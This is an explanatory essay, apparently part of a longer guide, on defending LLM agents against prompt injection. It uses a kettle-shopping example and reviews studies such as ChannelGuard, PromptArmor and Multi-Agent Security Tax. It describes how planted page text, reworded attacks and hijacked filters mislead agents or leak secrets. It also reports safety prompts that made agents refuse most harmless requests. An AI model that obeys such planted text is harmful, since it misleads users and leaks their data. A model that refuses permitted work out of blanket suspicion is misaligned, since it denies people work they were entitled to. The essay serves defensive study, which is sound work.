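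Suppose one model reads kettle K's page, with its request to AI assistants, and a second model chooses a kettle without seeing any of the pages. In the worst case, the first model does whatever the page asks, and the format of its answer determines how far the damage spreads:

| Format | Worst answer | Effect on the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | A summary that repeats the request, invents a test result or links back to the page | It may follow the request, believe the claim or open the link |
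| Score from 1 to 5 | 5 | It overrates K |
| Yes or no to "Does it switch off when it boils?" | A false yes | It accepts K when it should reject it |

The developer chose the possible scores in advance, and none of them is an instruction, so the page can't give the second model a new task. But the false score still reaches the second model. If K's maker replaced the instruction with an invented laboratory test, a model that treated the test as real could return the same 5.

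The effect of a false score depends on how many other scores are averaged with it. Suppose a program scores ten reviews of each kettle, one review at a time, and K averages 3.3 while L averages 3.6. An injection that raises one of K's scores from 1 to 5 lifts K's average to 3.7, and K wins. If the program scores only K's own page, the attacker controls K's whole result.

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, treat four kinds of value as safe to pass on: whole numbers, decimals, true or false, and choices from a list that the developer has vetted. A program can return several of these at once, but only in short lists, because a long list of numbers could spell out a sentence. The developer has to vet the choices because if a program took them from the headings on K's page, K's maker could write an instruction as a heading.

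One of the three systems Jacob and colleagues tested is a shopping agent. A model with no control over the agent's actions reads each review and returns two whole numbers, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The model that clicks and buys receives these numbers instead of the review. Jacob and colleagues report that attack success fell to zero in all three systems.

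That result doesn't cover false scores, because the paper excludes misleading or bogus inputs from its definition of an attack. The paper also treats the reviews as the route for injections. But K's maker writes the product description, so a developer would have to restrict that text in the same way.

Fixed fields also leave out any information the developer didn't anticipate. If L's maker has recalled the kettle and the form has no field for recalls, the warning disappears along with any injected instructions.

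### Map-reduce and quarantined models

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* describes two ways to build a larger system on this principle. In both, the model that reads untrusted text has no access to tools.

| Pattern | Who reads untrusted text | Who may act | What the system gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map-reduce | A separate model call for each document | A program or model that receives only restricted results | Details outside the fixed fields, and links between documents |
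| Quarantined model | A model that the planner calls when needed | A planning model that never sees the text | Decisions that depend on what the text says |

In map-reduce, the "map" step processes each document separately, and the "reduce" step combines the results. An ordinary program can combine them using a rule whose output a single bad result can't change much, as RobustRAG does with its separate answers. Alternatively, a model with tools can read the results after a program has checked that each one is, for example, a number.

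One example in the paper is an assistant that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model call reads each file and answers whether it is an invoice. An injection in a malicious file can cause a false yes and get that file included, but it can't make the assistant search for other files. This protection holds only if the model that sends the email attaches the files without reading them. If it reads them to write a covering note, the injection reaches a model with tools.

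For product recommendations, the paper suggests checking each review against fixed categories such as "good price" and "easy to use", then combining the results. A malicious review can still claim every category, as an ordinary fake review can, but it can't lower another product's rating. An injection could do that if one model read all the reviews together. However, someone has to choose the right categories in advance, though a model can suggest them if it does so before reading the reviews.

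The quarantined-model pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, allows free text but hides it from the planner:

1. The planning model receives the user's request and decides which tools to call.
2. When the task requires reading untrusted text, the planner sends it to the quarantined model, which has no tools.
3. A program stores the answer under a name, such as `$ADDRESS`. The planner can use the name but can't see the answer.
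4. When the planner calls a tool with `$ADDRESS`, the program fills in the real value.

This works well if the planner only has to move the text somewhere. For example, it can show the user a summary without reading it. But it can't choose between two kettles if it isn't allowed to see their descriptions. Jacob and colleagues give the example of an agent that fixes software bugs. Without access to the bug reports, the planner would have to guess what was wrong. They solve this by letting a few fixed values through, such as the bug's type and line number.

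An answer hidden from the planner can still do harm when the program uses it. If the quarantined model finds the wrong address, the planner sends the email there. If the quarantined model drafts a reply, an injection can put instructions in the draft that target the recipient's own AI assistant, which might read them.

More recent designs keep the same separation. In *SPA* (2026), a system for agents that handle a series of requests, the quarantined model has no tools and no memory of the plan, and a schema restricts the form of each reply. However, a reply that follows the schema can still contain an instruction if one of the fields accepts any text.

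### What a restricted answer can still reveal

Even a yes-or-no answer can leak private information. Suppose the planner gives the quarantined model the shopper's budget and asks whether K is affordable. An injection on K's page could make the model answer yes only if the budget is above £100. If a yes leads the agent to open K's checkout page, K's maker can infer from the visit that the budget is probably above £100.

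*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses computer-checked proofs to study leaks of this kind. The proofs compare an agent with a copy that has the same plan and restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The agent counts as secure if an injection reveals nothing that the attacker couldn't also have learned from the copy. In the quarantined-model pattern, an injection can only corrupt an answer, but that answer can depend on everything the planner put in the question, including secrets.

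A developer can reduce this risk by leaving the budget out of the question and having an ordinary program compare the budget with the price. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) also describes tags that can stop an agent from sending out answers computed from secrets, but a tag on the answer wouldn't necessarily hide which page the agent opens next.

The timing of a restriction also matters. Dongol proves that, for agents that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted, removing every tool an injection could call no later than the first untrusted read prevents extra leaks of this kind. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call and that the model's responses to tools or secrets don't affect when it obeys an injection. If the agent reads K's page before giving up its email tool, an injection can use the tool before it is removed.

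These proofs concern leaks, so they don't establish that the agent will recommend the right kettle. Dongol points out that an agent that refuses every action would also pass. Developers therefore have to test separately whether the agent completes its tasks.

### ChannelGuard's checks between models

Many systems can't replace all their messages with scores. *ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) keeps free text and checks it at six points. Its test system has a planner, three workers that use a tool and a shared memory, and a model that combines the workers' answers. The checks cover the user's message, the planner's instructions, tool results, memories, the workers' answers, and the combined answers before the last model reads them.

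At each point, a small program compares every sentence with 20 known attack phrases, using embeddings. It bases its decision on the highest similarity it finds:

- At 0.60 or above, it blocks the text.
- From 0.42 up to 0.60, it passes on only the first two sentences.
- Below 0.42, it passes on the whole text.

An attack counted as successful if a harmless marker word appeared in the final answer. Each entry in the table gives the success rate on 30 questions, first without ChannelGuard and then with it.

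| Attack | GPT-5 | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the user's message | 33% → 17% | 80% → 3% | 77% → 10% |
| Instruction reworded to avoid the list | 67% → 67% | 63% → 60% | 57% → 57% |
| Instruction in a tool result | 0% → 0% | 7% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

ChannelGuard greatly reduced ordinary attacks in the user's message on the two smaller models. The drop for GPT-5 could be due to chance. Accuracy on 30 mathematics problems didn't change, and each check took about five milliseconds.

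ChannelGuard barely affected the reworded attacks, which represent an attacker who knows the phrase list. A language model acting as a classifier cut their success rate to 0% on Qwen and Llama and to 43% on GPT-5. But this comparison favours the classifier, because the attacker had reworded the text to avoid the phrase list, not to fool the classifier.

Hossain and colleagues emphasise that ChannelGuard blocked all 30 tool-result attacks on each of five models, including two Claude models that aren't in the table. But only two of those 150 attacks succeeded without ChannelGuard, both on Qwen, so there was almost no harm to prevent, although the test does show that the program recognises these attacks.

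The phrase list also had an advantage because three of its 20 phrases contained the marker word that the attacks were meant to produce. One of those three was the closest match in more blocks than any other phrase. When Hossain and colleagues replaced the marker with a random one, the program still blocked 90 of 90 tool and memory attacks on Qwen and 88 of 90 on Llama. The program therefore doesn't rely only on the marker, although it still depends on familiar wording.

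The check before the final model is the most relevant one for systems that combine drafts, but at the usual setting it never blocked anything. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the check would protect a synthesising model from a malicious draft.

### Keeping only the first sentences

Hossain and colleagues prove when shortening a text removes an injection. Suppose the injected part begins after k ordinary sentences and continues to the end, and the program keeps the first N sentences:

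```
k ≥ N:  none of the injected sentences gets through
k < N:  the first injected sentence gets through unchanged
```

With N set to two, an instruction that follows two ordinary sentences is removed entirely. If it follows only one, its first sentence remains, which may be enough for the injection to work. If the instruction comes first, its first two sentences remain.

Shortening tool results stopped a larger share of attacks than shortening user prompts, mostly because of where the injections were placed. The injections in user prompts came before the question, where shortening preserves them. When the program shortened a user prompt, the attack failed in 77% of cases with GPT-5, 51% with Qwen and 41% with Llama. The injections in tool results came after the tool's normal output, and every attack failed when the program shortened a tool result.

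The perfect result for tools is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on 2, 23 and 32 cases for the three models, compared with 182 to 248 for user prompts. It also counts every run that ended safely, whatever the reason, and attacks through tool results almost never succeeded anyway.

The shortened tool results may not have contained injections. With three workers in each of 30 runs, there were presumably 90 poisoned tool results per model, and the program recorded exactly 90 blocks at that point. This suggests that it blocked all the poisoned results and shortened only results from runs where the attacker had planted text elsewhere.

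The theorem is sound, but it helps only if the attacker can't choose where the injection goes. Someone who adds a comment at the bottom of a page may not have that choice. But K's maker writes the whole page and can put the injection first, so shortening would keep it and remove the honest description.

### Filters that are language models

A filter that checks for a list of known phrases misses attacks worded in new ways, so many developers use a language model as the filter. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2025) tested two such arrangements in *A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks*. In one, a coordinating model reads the user's message first and refuses it if it looks like an attack. In the other, a guard model checks the answer before the user sees it.

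The tests used 55 attacks in the user's message, including commands to ignore the rules, attempts to extract data, role-play and disguised code. The targets were two old models, ChatGLM-6B and Llama 2 13B. Attacks succeeded 20% to 30% of the time without a defence and never with one. Only half of the 400 runs counted in the paper had the defence switched on.

A simple rule-based filter also stopped every attack, so the experiment can't show that language models make better filters. The filter's patterns came from the same set of attacks it was tested on. None of the attackers adapted to the defence, and the paper leaves adaptive attacks and indirect injection for future work.

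Paul and Nandy tested a broader set of attacks on their six-agent system. Their 14 types include injections through user messages, tool results and messages between agents, as well as attacks that spread through the coordinating agent. They combined four defences:

- **Signed messages** record which agents a message came from, and the receiver checks the record before acting. This cut the success of attacks between agents by 91%.
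- **Sanitisation** cleans text whenever it passes between agents or arrives from a tool. This cut the success of indirect injection by 78%.
- **Limited tools** give each agent only what its role requires. This eliminated attempts to gain another agent's permissions.
- **Anomaly detection** looks for unusual patterns of messages. It caught 84% of the attacks that spread through the coordinator.

Together, these measures reduced overall attack success from 31.2% to 4.2%. Some of them don't depend on recognising a malicious message. For example, an agent without a payment tool can't make a payment, however persuasive the injection is. Signatures verify who sent a message, but not whether its content is safe. If a tool result hijacks the compliance agent, that agent can still sign a false approval.

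A 78% reduction from the original rate of 43% would still leave indirect injection succeeding about 9% of the time. Paul and Nandy say in their workshop slides that attackers who adapt to a defence succeed more than 85% of the time against single-mechanism defences. They give no figure for adaptive attacks on their four defences together, so the 4.2% may not hold against an attacker who knows about all of them.

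### How an attacker can hijack the filter

A filtering model has to read hostile text to judge it, so an injection can target the filter as well as the agent it protects. The injection might imitate the end of a completed security check, much as the planted text in Pandey and Bhujang's logs imitated a finished analysis.

A filter can still be more reliable than the agent it protects, even if both use the same model. *PromptArmor* (2025) describes a filter that looks for injected text and removes it before the agent reads the input. Attacks succeeded 55% of the time against an undefended GPT-4.1 agent, but the same kind of model could detect injections accurately when that was its only task. The paper also reports that the filter withstood attacks designed to evade it. In tests by Dash and colleagues, however, the filter missed most of the attacks that looked like ordinary facts or records.

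An attacker has to get past the filter and then hijack the agent. As with voting, the filter adds less protection if it fails on the same injections as the agent, which is more likely when both use similar models.

A filter that returns only "pass" or "block" can make the wrong choice, but it can't add anything to the text the agent reads. If the filter instead writes a cleaned version of the text, an injection that hijacks it can insert new text. A developer can prevent this by having the filter only mark suspicious passages, which an ordinary program then deletes. A hijacked filter could still leave an injection in place or mark K's bad reviews for deletion.

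*Design Patterns* concludes that filters make attacks harder but aren't guaranteed to stop them. Dongol cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks bypassed 12 recent defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks. These results are a reason to put a filter in front of a restricted agent, so that an injection the filter misses can do less harm.

### When suspicion makes agents less useful

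A developer can also make agents less likely to act on one another's messages. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. After the agents had begun their normal work, the researchers sent one of them a malicious instruction. The attack succeeded if the instruction spread far enough to make the laboratory's robot cause an explosion.

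One kind of defence added a safety instruction to each agent's prompt. The other, called a vaccine, gave agents a false memory of having safely handled a different malicious message. Both kinds had a passive version, in which agents only resist the attack, and an active version, in which they also try to stop it from spreading.

Cooperation was measured by how often agents agreed to carry out unusual but harmless requests. The table gives averages over five OpenAI models from 2024 or earlier.

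| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 87% |
| Passive instruction | 87% | 52% |
| Active instruction | 88% | 61% |
| Passive vaccine | 83% | 88% |
| Active vaccine | 90% | 88% |

The safety instructions made the system safer but also made agents refuse many harmless requests. The trade-off was clearest with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Without a defence, it prevented explosions in 81% of simulations and accepted 92% of harmless requests. With active instructions, it prevented every explosion but accepted only 17% of harmless requests.

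The vaccines didn't reduce cooperation on average, so the results don't establish that security always does. An example of good behaviour may help a model distinguish malicious requests from unusual ones, whereas a general warning makes it suspicious of both. The effects also varied between models. Safety instructions appeared to make GPT-3.5 Turbo less safe, and the passive vaccine did not help GPT-4o mini, which still caused an explosion in half of its simulations.

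Agreeing to an odd request is only a rough measure of cooperation, and Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that it may not predict how well a group completes its work. They also tested only 12 malicious prompts and no attacker who adapted to the defences. An attacker who knew about the vaccines could try messages that looked nothing like the remembered attack.

The agents usually reworded the malicious instruction as they passed it on, sometimes turning it into a routine request from a colleague. A filter that looks for known attack phrases could therefore miss the later versions even if the attacker didn't disguise the first one.
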